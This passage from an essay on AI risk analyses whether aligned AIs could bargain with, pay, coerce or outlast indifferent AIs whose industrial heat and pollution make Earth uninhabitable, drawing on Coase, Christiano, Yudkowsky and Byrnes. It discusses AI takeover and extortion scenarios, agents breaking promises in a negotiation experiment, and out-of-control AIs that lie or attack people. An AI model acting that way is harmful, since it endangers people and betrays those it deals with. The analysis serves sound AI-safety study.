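In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) explained such deals with the example of a farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray onto the farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6. If the cattle-raiser owes nothing for the damage, the farmer would pay him up to $3 a year to give up the third steer, and he accepts if that steer earns him less than the farmer offers. If the law makes him pay for the crops, the third steer costs him $3 a year in damages, so again he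 keeps it only if it earns him more than that. The law affects who pays whom, but not the size of the herd.

Besides clear rights, such deals need bargaining to be easy, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Coase thought government rules might work better than private deals for smoke, because it affects so many people.

AI may greatly reduce the cost of bargaining. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts, though they also expect congestion and prices that are harder to compare. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, wrote that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, described a hopeful vision of society along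 the same lines in a personal essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. If they are right, the number of people who share the air need not prevent a bargain, because AIs could negotiate for all of them, but those people would still have to be able to afford the price.

### When aligned AIs can afford the deal

Suppose aligned AIs hold a share f of the world's output and will spend a fraction w of it on sparing Earth. The other AIs hold the remaining 1 − f, and sparing Earth would cost them a fraction p of their output. The payment has to cover that cost:

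f × w ≥ (1 − f) × p

The deal is therefore affordable only if

p ≤ f × w / (1 − f)

The table gives the largest p that the aligned side can cover:

| Aligned share of output | Spending 1% of it | Spending 10% of it | Spending all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | Any cost | Any cost |
| 90% | 9% | 90% | Any cost |
| 50% | 1% | 10% | Any cost |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

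Aligned AIs with 99% of output could pay the others to shut down completely for little more than 1% of their own output. If aligned AIs had only 1% of output, they could pay the others to spare a habitable Earth only if p were about 1% or less, even if they spent everything.

The formula gives the lowest price the other AIs could accept. They may hold out for more, up to what a habitable Earth is worth to the people paying. The payment must be something the other AIs can use, such as energy or computers.

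In the toy model with one polluter, how much influence the aligned blocs must offer the polluter depends on what it expects to get by refusing. If it expects its share to rise from 1% to 15% while they abstain, they could give it those 14 percentage points in exchange for a promise not to pollute. They would end up with 85%, the same as without a deal, but Earth would stay habitable. This is better for them than polluting and keeping 99% if they value a habitable Earth at more than 14% of all influence. If they could credibly threaten to pollute in response to the polluter, a token share could be enough.

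### How much it costs to spare Earth

While industry is on Earth, sparing the planet could mean growing much more slowly. At the toy model's growth rates, an AI that chooses harmless industry has 25% less output after one year than it could have had, 44% less after two and 58% less after three. Suppose indifferent AIs run 99 of the 100 blocs. They would make Earth uninhabitable in 3.3 years, and choosing harmless industry instead would leave them with about 62% less output by then. The 1% minority can compensate them for only about a sixtieth of that loss.

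Better clean technology would lower p, but it would have to be nearly as good as dirty technology. For restraint to leave industry only 1% smaller by the time dirty industry would have grown 10,000-fold, clean industry would have to grow 99.9% as fast.

The cost could be far lower once industry is in space. Earth is a disc of radius r at distance d from the Sun, so the fraction of the Sun's light that it intercepts is

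πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If AIs collected all the rest, an aligned group with 1% of the total could compensate them for Earth's portion with about one part in 22 million of its own output.

However, leaving a gap for the sunlight might not be enough. The collectors would give off the captured energy as heat. If they were closer to the Sun than Earth is and radiated evenly in all directions, this heat would roughly double the energy reaching Earth. By the formula that Balbi and Lingam used, the planet would warm by more than 50°C. The AIs would also have to point their radiators away from Earth, which would take more of their output than leaving the gap, though probably still a tiny fraction.

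The AIs might want Earth's rock and metal as well as its sunlight. Earth makes up about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so if the AIs' output depended on rock and metal from the planets, no small minority could compensate them for sparing it. If output depended on the mass of all the planets, Earth's share would be only about 0.2%, and a 1% minority could cover the loss with 22% of its own output, but most of that mass is gas in Jupiter and Saturn.

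Almost all industry is still on Earth, and an AI would have to build its first space factories and launch sites here. Sparing Earth would therefore slow the AI's growth most in the early years. An AI that cares mainly about distant stars may accept a few years of slow growth, but it will mind if a rival could use those years to get ahead.

### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argued against the view that superintelligent AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77 out of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion. Arnault could easily give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. An AI that doesn't care about people would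 likewise do slightly better by taking all the sunlight.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could buy the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it doesn't show that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land and sunlight it uses. After cars replaced horses, for example, the horses' work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

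He is right about people who have only their labour to sell, but the argument is much weaker when applied to aligned AIs that own energy and can pay with it. An AI that gives up one unit of sunlight and receives two in return has no cheaper supplier. It would refuse only if it could take the payment by force and keep the sunlight too, so the deal depends on whether the aligned AIs can defend what they own.

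Other answers suggest that the AI might spare Earth without being paid. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader estimated that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, or 0.1% of his wealth. An AI with even a slight concern for people could leave Earth its sunlight by giving up a far smaller fraction of its resources. Another replied that Arnault chooses his own causes, and that an AI might prefer causes other than humans, such as its obsolete predecessors. Several readers thought that humans have a better claim than a stranger asking for money, because humans already exist and only want to keep what they have.

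An AI that cares slightly about humans may well keep them alive, but it is less likely to preserve the Earth, because it could keep everyone alive somewhere else with fewer resources. By Yudkowsky's figures, keeping every human body running would take 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. People who pay the AI can insist on a habitable Earth as a condition of the deal.

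### Property and the air

One commenter who disagreed with Yudkowsky argued that AIs would leave people alone for their own protection. An AI that attacked people for their resources would have to fight them and break the laws that protect everyone, and other AIs would trust it less after seeing it rob a weaker party. In return, it would get materials it could easily find elsewhere. AIs that expect newer models to overtake them have a further reason to uphold property rights, since they will be the weaker party one day. Similarly, people don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because they hope to be old themselves.

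A defender of the essay replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology might need fewer resources to get rid of people than to trade with them, and might have no rivals whose opinion mattered. That would be a world with one dominant AI. In a multipolar world, the commenter's argument is quite a good reason to expect AIs to respect ownership of land, money and machines.

An AI's record of respecting property and keeping contracts is a poor reason to expect it to avoid damaging the atmosphere. Overheating the planet with a factory isn't theft, and the factory's owner may have kept every contract. Property law has also often allowed damage to neighbours. Coase noted that British railways authorised by Parliament generally didn't have to pay for woods that their engines set on fire, as long as they took proper precautions. Courts in nuisance cases also weighed the harm against the usefulness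 of the business that caused it.

A law could create a right to clean air, and it would matter a great deal who received it. Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser reach the same result whichever of them holds the right, because the farmer can afford to pay, but a 1% minority often can't. If the minority owned the right to a habitable climate, it could refuse to sell at any price. If the other AIs owned the right to pollute, the minority would have to buy them out, which it could never afford to do in the toy model.

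An AI majority has little reason to give people such a right. AIs benefit from rules against theft because they own things others could steal, but they have no use for clean air. People would have a better chance of creating the right early, while they still hold most of the power. AIs might later uphold it to avoid unsettling the laws that protect their own property.

### Who pays, and who has to agree

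Every owner who wants a habitable Earth would prefer the others to pay for it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why even free negotiation would not solve a similar problem. In its model, companies save money by replacing workers with AI, but the workers then spend less, and other companies bear most of the lost sales. If half of the companies agree to maximise their combined profit, they take only half of the lost sales into account. Only an agreement among all the companies removes the problem, and each company can gain by leaving that agreement.

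Paying a polluter is somewhat easier, because part of the group can secure the whole benefit. Suppose a habitable Earth is worth as much to the owners as all the influence in the world, and the deal requires giving the polluter 14% of that influence. If half of the owners handed over the full amount, their half of the benefit would be worth more than three times what they gave up. They would still resent the owners who gave nothing, and each would rather be one of them. A contract that takes effect only when enough owners have signed removes the risk of contributing to a deal that fails, but an owner who expects the others to reach the target can still refuse to sign.

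If the price fell to one part in 2.2 billion of the world's output, free-riding would hardly matter, because an owner with five billionths of that output could pay the full price with a tenth of that share.

The AIs that receive the money are a harder problem. In the toy model, a single polluter can make Earth uninhabitable, so every indifferent AI has to accept the deal. Each of them can wait until the others have signed and then demand nearly everything the planet is worth to the payers. Holding out is less of a problem among owners who all need Earth, because an owner who holds out too long loses the planet too.

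### Keeping the bargain

The AI also has to keep its promise after it has the money. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents keep promises in a board game. Two copies of the same language model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each player started with almost all its chips in one colour, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to provide chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

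Across six models, the agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. Rates for individual models ranged from 1% to 94%. The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts that the game's software carried out automatically. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts in ordinary language, which another AI interpreted during the game, worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with automatic contracts. The agents often treated an incomplete contract as a reason not to make the further trades they needed.

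The results for unequal players are more worrying for a deal over Earth. On some boards, only one player could reach the goal alone. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. An AI that doesn't need a habitable planet is in the stronger player's position and has little reason to sign a contract that brings it nothing. Wyse and colleagues tested older models only against copies of themselves, and more capable agents might find deals that help both sides. The game's software had complete control over both players, while an AI that owns most of the world's industry may be beyond anyone's control.

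The payers could protect themselves by paying in instalments and stopping as soon as the AI broke its promise. A breach would be hard to hide because factories on that scale give off heat that satellites can detect. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, by contrast, companies can't see how much work their rivals have automated. But the instalments would have to grow, since for as long as industry stayed on Earth, the AI would give up more each year by holding back. They would also fail if the AI became strong enough to take the payers' wealth, or if it could gain more from one burst of pollution than from all the remaining payments.

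### New polluters and threats

Payment can also create pollution. Coase described a strip of land that would cost $11 to farm and yield a crop worth $10, so nobody would normally farm it. But if a neighbour's cattle would trample the crop and the neighbour would have to pay for the damage, the farmer can threaten to plant the strip and collect money for leaving it empty. Likewise, a cattle-raiser who expects to be paid for reducing his herd can enlarge it first. Coase treated such moves as preliminaries to a bargain, which affect how much money changes hands but not the final number of cattle.

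That is reasonable for two neighbours with a fixed amount of land, but anyone with enough money can start another AI company. If the payment exceeds the cost of setting up a new polluter, more will appear until the payers run out of money. Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which let chemical plants earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the planet more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that plants in Russia produced more HFC-23 once they could earn credits for destroying it.

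The payers could avoid some of this by compensating only industry that existed before a certain date. They could also pay the existing AIs a fixed total and make the payment depend on the condition of the planet, so that every new polluter would reduce what those AIs received. The AIs would then have a reason to keep newcomers out.

An AI that demands payment to give up something it would have done anyway is asking for compensation. If it builds harmful factories only because people might pay it to close them, it is making a threat. In Christiano's extreme case, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it.

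Suppose that everyone in this case cares only about their share. The other 99% keep half the world if they give in, whereas if they refuse, they keep 99% of it if the threat is a bluff and nothing if it is not. They should give in if they think the chance of destruction is above 49.5%. The group making the threat has only its 1% to lose and could end up with fifty times as much, so threatening is worthwhile even with little more than a 2% chance of success.

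Any group that can destroy the world can use this strategy, but it can't work for all of them, because once two groups have each taken half, nothing is left for a third. A majority that gives in to the first threat also shows everyone else that threats succeed. The strategy is even easier for an AI that threatens only Earth's habitability, because it loses nothing it values by carrying out the threat.

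The usual answer to extortion is to announce in advance that threats will not be rewarded. The payers would compensate an AI for giving up factories that would have been profitable without the payments, but no others. If the AI believes this, it has no reason to build factories just to threaten people. But it could disguise a threat as ordinary business by finding some use for the factories, and it would need no disguise for harmful industry that really does grow faster. People who need the planet may also be unable to keep refusing once the damage begins, unless they have another way to stop it.

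## Stopping the damage by force or repairing it

At the end of his post on the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano doubted that a large coalition of humans would have to rely on it. He wrote that a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad, without copying its strategy. In the toy model, the 99 aligned blocs would close the polluter's factories instead of building similar ones.

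The power to forbid can protect things that a share cannot, including the air, but it is harder to use. A bloc can copy a rival on its own, whereas forbidding something requires the majority to agree on a rule, follow it, detect violations, and enforce it on an AI that may resist.

### Attack and defence when the harm comes from a factory

The offence-defence balance is the resources needed to do harm compared with those needed to prevent it. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* explains that scholars of war usually use the term more narrowly, to mean whether a particular territory is easier to seize or to hold, given a particular pair of states. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic account in 1978, and experts still disagree about how to apply it.

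An AI that runs a polluting factory only has to guard it, while anyone who wants to close the factory has to break in or cut off its power. Weapons that favour the attacker would therefore make the pollution easier to stop. This reverses the usual worry about AI, in which people have to protect thousands of targets and a hostile AI needs to hit only one.

People can also leave the factory running and undo its effects by removing its gases from the air or cooling the planet. The outcome then depends on whether cleaning up costs more than polluting.

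### Noticing the damage and having the right to stop it

Heat on a dangerous scale is very hard to hide. One terawatt is a twentieth of the world's present energy use. If a polluter released that much heat over 1,000 square kilometres, the ground would give off as much extra heat, day and night, as it receives from the midday sun. Generating a terawatt with solar panels would take about 25,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sardinia. Satellites could easily detect the heat or the panels.

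They would also notice it, and know who was responsible, long before they felt any effect. Suppose a polluter starts with 1% of the world's energy use and doubles its use every year. After 6.6 years, it would use as much energy as the whole world does today, which would warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. It would need another nine years to warm Earth by 6°C.

Chemicals are harder to trace. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone, had been rising since about 2012. The increase was only about 13,000 tonnes a year. By 2019, scientists had traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Finding the source took about seven years from when emissions began to rise. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 128-fold in that time.

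Finding the factory does not give anyone the right to close it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that aligned AIs serve people who have to obey the law, so the AIs have to obey it too. A private security company can do little outside its clients' computers. The police can act only after someone breaks a law on their territory, so they could not lawfully stop an AI from taking over the world if it broke no law. An army or a secret service can reach further, but other countries may treat what it does as an act of war.

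An AI that overheats the planet with licensed factories is in this position. Its human owner might be horrified and let the authorities switch it off, but an owner who is getting rich from the factories might not. The majority would need to pass a law first. It has the votes, and a law against releasing too much heat is much easier to write than one against taking over the world.

A limit on heat would also suit a policy of deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says deterrence needs clear limits that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out a threat. It expresses doubt that rival states can meet these conditions when the forbidden activity is AI development. Heat is easier to measure than the capabilities of a secret AI, so the difficulty with a heat limit would mostly be whether states are able and willing to carry out the threat.

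### Closing down a defended industry

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider AI projects easy to sabotage. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might hack the project to corrupt the AI's training, or bomb the data centre. To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends that states build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. It also recommends that governments track advanced chips, mainly to keep them from terrorists. A majority could use the same controls to deny chips to a polluting AI that cannot yet make its own.

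Sabotage of this kind works best in the early years, while the AI depends on a few buildings and on suppliers it does not own. Later the majority would face an entire industrial base. Let c be what it costs the majority, in units of its own yearly output, to shut down one unit of the polluter's yearly output. If the majority produces R times as much as the polluter and can spend a fraction w of one year's output on the job, it can close everything only if

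c ≤ w × R

In the toy model, R falls by a quarter every year:

| Time since the polluter started | Majority's output compared with the polluter's | Highest affordable c, spending 10% | Highest affordable c, spending everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 99 to 1 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 3.3 years | 38 to 1 | 3.8 | 38 |
| 6.6 years | 15 to 1 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 10 years | 5.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

At the start, the majority can stop the damage by force with a tenth of its output, even if wrecking a factory takes nine times what the factory produces in a year. By the tenth year, a tenth of the majority's output is enough only if wrecking a factory takes less than the factory produces in a year.

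Destroying part of a growing industry only delays it. If the industry doubles every year, destroying 90% of it sets it back 3.3 years. The majority would have to attack repeatedly, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether repeated sabotage is practical. German arms production roughly tripled between early 1942 and mid-1944 despite heavy bombing.

It would be better if the threat of force were enough, but an AI with a small share has little to lose. In the toy model, the polluter's share rises from 1% to 15% if nobody stops it. Suppose it loses everything if it is stopped. A 7% chance of success is then worth about as much as the 1% it already has, so it will abstain only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 93%. Payment would help by giving the AI more to lose. If the aligned blocs gave it 5% of the world's output for as long as it respected the limit, a 67%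 chance of being stopped would be enough to deter it.

The fighting could itself damage the planet. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could put so much soot into the upper atmosphere that more than five billion people would starve. Conventional attacks on industry are less dangerous. In 1991, retreating Iraqi soldiers set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells. The fires burned for months but barely affected the world's climate, because most of the smoke stayed low and soon washed out. Cutting power lines or corrupting software would do even less harm. But the majority could not choose the other side's weapons, and an AI that had polluted without meaning harm might start attacking people once they attacked its factories.

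This risk makes delay tempting. While the loss of a habitable Earth is only a forecast, war may look more dangerous. By the time the loss is nearly certain and even a desperate war may be worth fighting, the majority has lost most of its advantage.

### Whether good AIs can contain bad ones

Steve Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even powerful good AIs would often fail to protect the world, partly because attacking is easier than defending and partly because their owners would not trust them enough to let them do what defence requires. He did not expect better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society to solve the problem. That left extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing everyone from building artificial general intelligence, or letting friendly AIs defend the world without humans being able to correct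 them. He thought responsible people would be reluctant to use their AIs so aggressively.

In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, an introduction to his work on AI safety that he revised in 2024, Byrnes added that out-of-control AIs can steal, lie and start pandemics or blackouts, and that they don't have to reconcile the wishes of many human owners. He warned against expecting a large majority to win automatically. The Spanish conquistador Hernán Cortés used strategy, deception and treachery to take control of a population that outnumbered his men 5,000 to one. The majority may also not know that it is in a fight.

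That last point is weaker when the danger is industrial heat, because everyone can see the factories. But people may see them as a source of cheap goods, which would strengthen Byrnes's point about reluctance. Closing the factories would mean attacking a business that had never attacked anyone, to prevent damage that might be ten years away. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two cases from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, although nuclear weapons are far more obviously dangerous than factories. This restraint weighs against Shulman's expectation that the great powers would step in.

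Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technology and progress, argued that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, which he saw as grounds for optimism. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The share of the world's population that dies in war has varied greatly since 1400, with no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to tanks. He suggested that the reason may be that every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and a hacker has secrets to protect, so a technology that makes attack easier also threatens the people who use it.

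*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance, since wars can last longer and kill more people when defence is strong. Changes in territory might be a better measure, and by that measure the strongest powers have gained. Four countries now hold about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago surely held far less than 1%. Even if the balance recovers in the long run, one side could have the advantage long enough to destroy the other first.

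The reply's most relevant objection is that an AI may not need a defence against its own weapons. If it made the atmosphere unbreathable, people would have to spend enormous sums on sealed environments, while the AI would hardly be affected. A commenter doubted that human wars teach us much here, because the victor nearly always wants a habitable place left afterwards. He argued that people can already ruin the planet for civilisation, and that the only defence so far has been to persuade one another not to. The essay's author agreed that this changes the calculation a great deal, but still thought it useful to ask, for example, whether people could keep an AI from seizing nuclear weapons.

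The reply is right about this case, because Tabarrok's explanation depends on attackers needing the same things as their victims, which isn't true of an AI that can live without clean air. His evidence still gives some reason to doubt that a small group of AIs will suddenly be able to beat everyone else in a war, which is good news for a majority that decides to use force.

Otto.barten and Martin tried to judge the balance between attack and defence field by field. They thought that biology strongly favours attackers, cybersecurity moderately favours them, and the balance in physical infrastructure depends on circumstances. They admit that these ratings are speculative, and they wrote parts of the analysis with AI. They also proposed a "single domain theorem", under which strength in all other fields is useless if an attacker can win in one field and that win is enough to take over. A habitable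 Earth is vulnerable in a similar way, because a majority that perfectly enforced limits on heat could still lose the ozone layer. They concluded that the balance remains uncertain, so the danger could persist in a multipolar world even if someone solved alignment.

### Repairing the damage

Repairing the damage avoids the fight. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished shared goods by how people's efforts combine to produce them. In the ordinary case, the efforts add up, as when the quality of a town's air depends on the total amount of coal its households burn. In other cases, the weakest effort decides the result. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike along one stretch of coast, and the sea comes in over the lowest dike. Sometimes only the best effort counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single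 hit saves the city.

When there are many polluters and each can grow only so far, the result depends on their combined restraint. But if one polluter keeps doubling, the restraint of 99 careful blocs cannot make up for it. Repair can work even if only one party does it, because a party that can cool the planet cools it for everyone and doesn't need the polluter's consent.

Consider waste heat of 3.9 watts per square metre, which would take about 100 times today's energy use. Earth absorbs sunlight at an average rate of

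1,360 × 0.7 / 4 ≈ 238 watts per square metre

Offsetting the waste heat therefore means blocking 3.9/238 of the sunlight, or about 1.6%. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of 127.5 million square kilometres, and 1.6% of that is about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. A real sunshade would have to be larger, because much of its shadow could miss Earth. The natural place for it is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth towards the Sun, where it could stay between the two. A thin shade would have to sit somewhat closer to the Sun to offset the push of sunlight, and up to half of its blurred shadow would then miss Earth.

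The sunshade would be vast, but it would need very little material for the heat it offsets. Each square kilometre offsets almost a gigawatt, if its whole shadow falls on Earth. In 2006, the astronomer Roger Angel estimated that a cloud of tiny spacecraft weighing 20 million tonnes in total could block 1.8% of sunlight for a few trillion dollars. That cost is a few per cent of the world's current annual economic output.

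At that price, one large owner might build the whole shade alone. Other owners may be unhappy that one party controls the temperature. Whoever can block 1.6% of sunlight is close to being able to block 8%, which would be enough to cause an ice age if there were no waste heat to offset.

The greater problem is that the task doubles whenever the polluter's heat doubles:

| Waste heat per square metre | Sunlight to block | Area of shade |
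|---|---|---|
| 3.9 watts | 1.6% | 2 million km² |
| 7.8 watts | 3.3% | 4 million km² |
| 20 watts | 8.4% | 11 million km² |
| 42 watts | 18% | 22 million km² |
| 172 watts | 72% | 92 million km² |
| 238 watts | 100% | 127.5 million km² |

Fewer than six doublings separate the top of the table from the bottom, where Earth is warm and completely dark. Crops would fail well before that. Balbi and Lingam expect a planet whose energy use grows by 1% a year to lose its habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. Even at that rate, the shade would have to grow from blocking 1.6% of sunlight to blocking all of it in about 410 years. Shade can delay the damage by several years if growth is fast and by centuries if it is slow, but somebody still has to stop the growth.

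A shade is also fragile. If it failed while offsetting 20 watts per square metre, and the heat went into the top 70 metres of the ocean, Earth would warm by about 3°C in the first year. The polluter might have a reason to attack the shade if its factories ran on solar panels.

Carbon dioxide is harder to clean up. Current machines use roughly 6 to 10 gigajoules to capture a tonne of it from the air, and burning enough coal to produce a tonne releases about 10 gigajoules. Cleaning up after a coal-burning AI would therefore take an energy supply almost as large as the AI's. A majority could manage that for a few years. A shade that blocked some sunlight could offset the warming with fewer resources, but the gas would stay in the air and keep acidifying the ocean.

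Repair, then, mainly gives a majority more time for enforcement. The majority could build a shade while it passed a law against further growth in heat, and the extra years would make a hasty war less tempting.

### What a minority can do

If aligned AIs run only one bloc in 100, they cannot forbid anything. Even if they used all their resources, c in the formula for closing factories could be at most about 0.01, so wrecking a factory would have to take no more than about a hundredth of the resources it produces. Hacking might occasionally take that little. But the other AIs could retaliate, and might find it easier to eliminate the minority than to tolerate the sabotage.

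Deterrence is more promising because the minority would not have to win. It would only have to threaten more damage than the other AIs would lose by sparing Earth. A small group is unlikely to manage this as long as the other AIs have a lot to gain from fast growth on Earth. Once most industry is in space, they would lose very little by sparing Earth, so even a modest threat might be enough if the minority could survive long enough to carry it out.

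Repair gives the minority better odds than force. If indifferent AIs hold 99% of output and the minority will spend a tenth of its own share, it can offset their damage as long as offsetting each harmful industry costs no more than 0.1% of that industry's output. Sunshades might be that cheap. A large nuclear plant gives off about 3 gigawatts of heat and contains several hundred thousand tonnes of concrete and steel. Offsetting that heat would take 3 to 6 square kilometres of shade, weighing 30 to 60 tonnes at 10 grams per square metre. Material in space costs far more per tonne than concrete on the ground, but the shade would weigh so much less than the plant that it could still be cheap enough.

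However, the minority's repairs would have to keep pace with the heat, and copying the others would help. If it built only harmless industry, its output would fall by a quarter every year relative to everyone else's, and it would soon be unable to pay for the repairs. If it grew as fast as the others by polluting, it would add only about 1% to the damage and could keep spending the same fraction of the world's output on repair. Even so, if all industry doubled every year, it would take only about 12.5 years for its heat to equal all the sunlight Earth absorbs.

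The minority's best hope is therefore to find allies among AIs that don't need the Earth. If those AIs care only about their shares, as the players in Taylor's theorem do, a limit that applied to all of them would not make them worse off. AIs that want as much total output as possible, or that fear a rival outside the agreement, would still need compensation. The rest would mainly need an inspector they could trust to catch cheats. A minority could afford the satellites for this, and it would have little reason to cover up cheating because it needs the limit to hold more than anyone else does.

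## Sealed habitats, stored people and what a share is worth without Earth

If every attempt to prevent the damage, pay others not to cause it, stop it or repair it fails, aligned AIs may still control 99% of the world's output when Earth becomes uninhabitable. A defender of the strategy-stealing assumption could call this a success, because Christiano's claim was about influence over the long-run future of the universe, and Earth is only one planet in a galaxy of more than 100 billion stars. Aligned AIs that lost Earth but kept their share would still have almost all the available resources, and could use them to build their owners somewhere else to live.

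This is the best defence of the assumption, and it is correct as a statement about shares. It also fits Carlsmith's distinction between labour, the values that direct it and the things valued. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. In a common vision of the future, AIs do all the labour, but people still supply the values. Each person's AI competes, earns money and if necessary fights wars, then brings home resources for its owner to enjoy away from the competition. Carlsmith thought this picture strange and open to many objections, but he used it to explain how human values might stay competitive when human workers cannot.

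People need air, and so does much of what they value, such as their children, even though the AIs working for them do not. The defence therefore works only if people can get elsewhere what they now need from Earth, and if losing the planet does not also reduce their AIs' share.

### Sealed habitats on Earth

The owner of a sealed habitat can keep people out, so its air is excludable and the copying argument applies to it again. A group that has kept its share of energy, steel and money can get a matching share of the available shelter.

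Biosphere 2, a glass-covered complex of about 1.2 hectares in Arizona, is the largest sealed habitat built to support people. Building it took seven years and cost about $200 million. Eight people entered in September 1991 and stayed for two years, with crops, goats, chickens, a small rainforest and a miniature ocean. Its wetlands treated the crew's waste water well enough to return it to the crops. Taber MacCallum, one of the crew, recalled in EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* that most people had expected the habitat to turn to green slime within weeks.

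The Biosphere 2 crew went hungry. Silverstone and Nelson (1996), in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2*, reported that the farm supplied about 80% of the food the crew needed. Crew members lost 10% to 20% of their weight and spent about 45% of their time growing and preparing food. Pests attacked the potatoes and beans, and the glass roof and its frame blocked at least half of the sunlight.

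The air caused more trouble. According to Nelson (1996), carbon dioxide ranged from under 1,000 to over 4,000 parts per million. Oxygen fell from 20.9% to about 14% in 16 months as it reacted with organic matter in the soil, and the managers had to add more from outside.

Later trials in China did better with fewer people and much less space. Beihang University sealed three people into a habitat called Lunar Palace 1 for 105 days in 2014, and four people into an upgraded version for 370 days, ending in 2018. The university calls the second trial the longest of its kind, though Biosphere 2's first mission lasted almost twice as long.

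| | Biosphere 2 | Lunar Palace 1, first trial | Lunar Palace 1, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside at a time | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Length of stay | 2 years | 105 days | 370 days |
| Crop area per person | 250 m² | 23 m² | 30 m² |
| Food produced inside | About 80% of needs | 55% by dry weight | 73% by dry weight |
| Oxygen | Fell to 14% before managers added more | Fully recycled | Fully recycled |

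Habitats this small have little spare capacity. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that in the first Chinese trial, 69 square metres of plants could not absorb all the carbon dioxide that three men breathed out, but could absorb what one man and two women did.

A refuge on a ruined Earth would have some advantages over these experiments. It wouldn't need to recycle everything, because its owners could filter the outside air, distil seawater and bring in minerals. Robots could do the farming. If the only problem were heat, a refuge might at first be little more than a well-cooled building with an indoor farm. A rich, automated economy could therefore quite likely keep some people alive this way.

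Sheltering everyone would be much harder. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* (Ellery, 2021) reports that Biosphere 2 used an average of 700 kilowatts from its generators. That is almost 90 kilowatts per person, about 34 times what the average person uses today. Supplying 8 billion people at that rate would take 700 terawatts, and the waste heat would warm Earth by about 0.4°C under Balbi and Lingam's formula. The habitats would cover 13 million square kilometres, more than the area of Canada, if they gave each person as much space as Biosphere 2 did. With the floor space per person of the second Chinese trial, they would cover only about 320,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Vietnam.

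Time is a tighter limit than land. In the toy model, a single polluter makes Earth uninhabitable after ten years. If builders started with one habitat for eight people and doubled the number of places every year, they would have room for about 8,000 people by then. Reaching 8 billion would take 30 years. Even a programme that had places for 8 million people by the end of its first year would need ten more years of doubling to reach 8 billion.

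Conditions outside would also keep getting worse. If energy use doubled every year, a refuge built for 12°C of warming would face 42°C about two years later.

Some people would therefore be left outside. Places in a refuge, unlike outdoor air, would go only to people who could pay for them or whom someone else chose to save. The poorer half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth. Even if aligned AIs held 99% of all resources, they could hold them on behalf of a few million owners, and the strategy-stealing assumption does not imply that anyone else would get a place.

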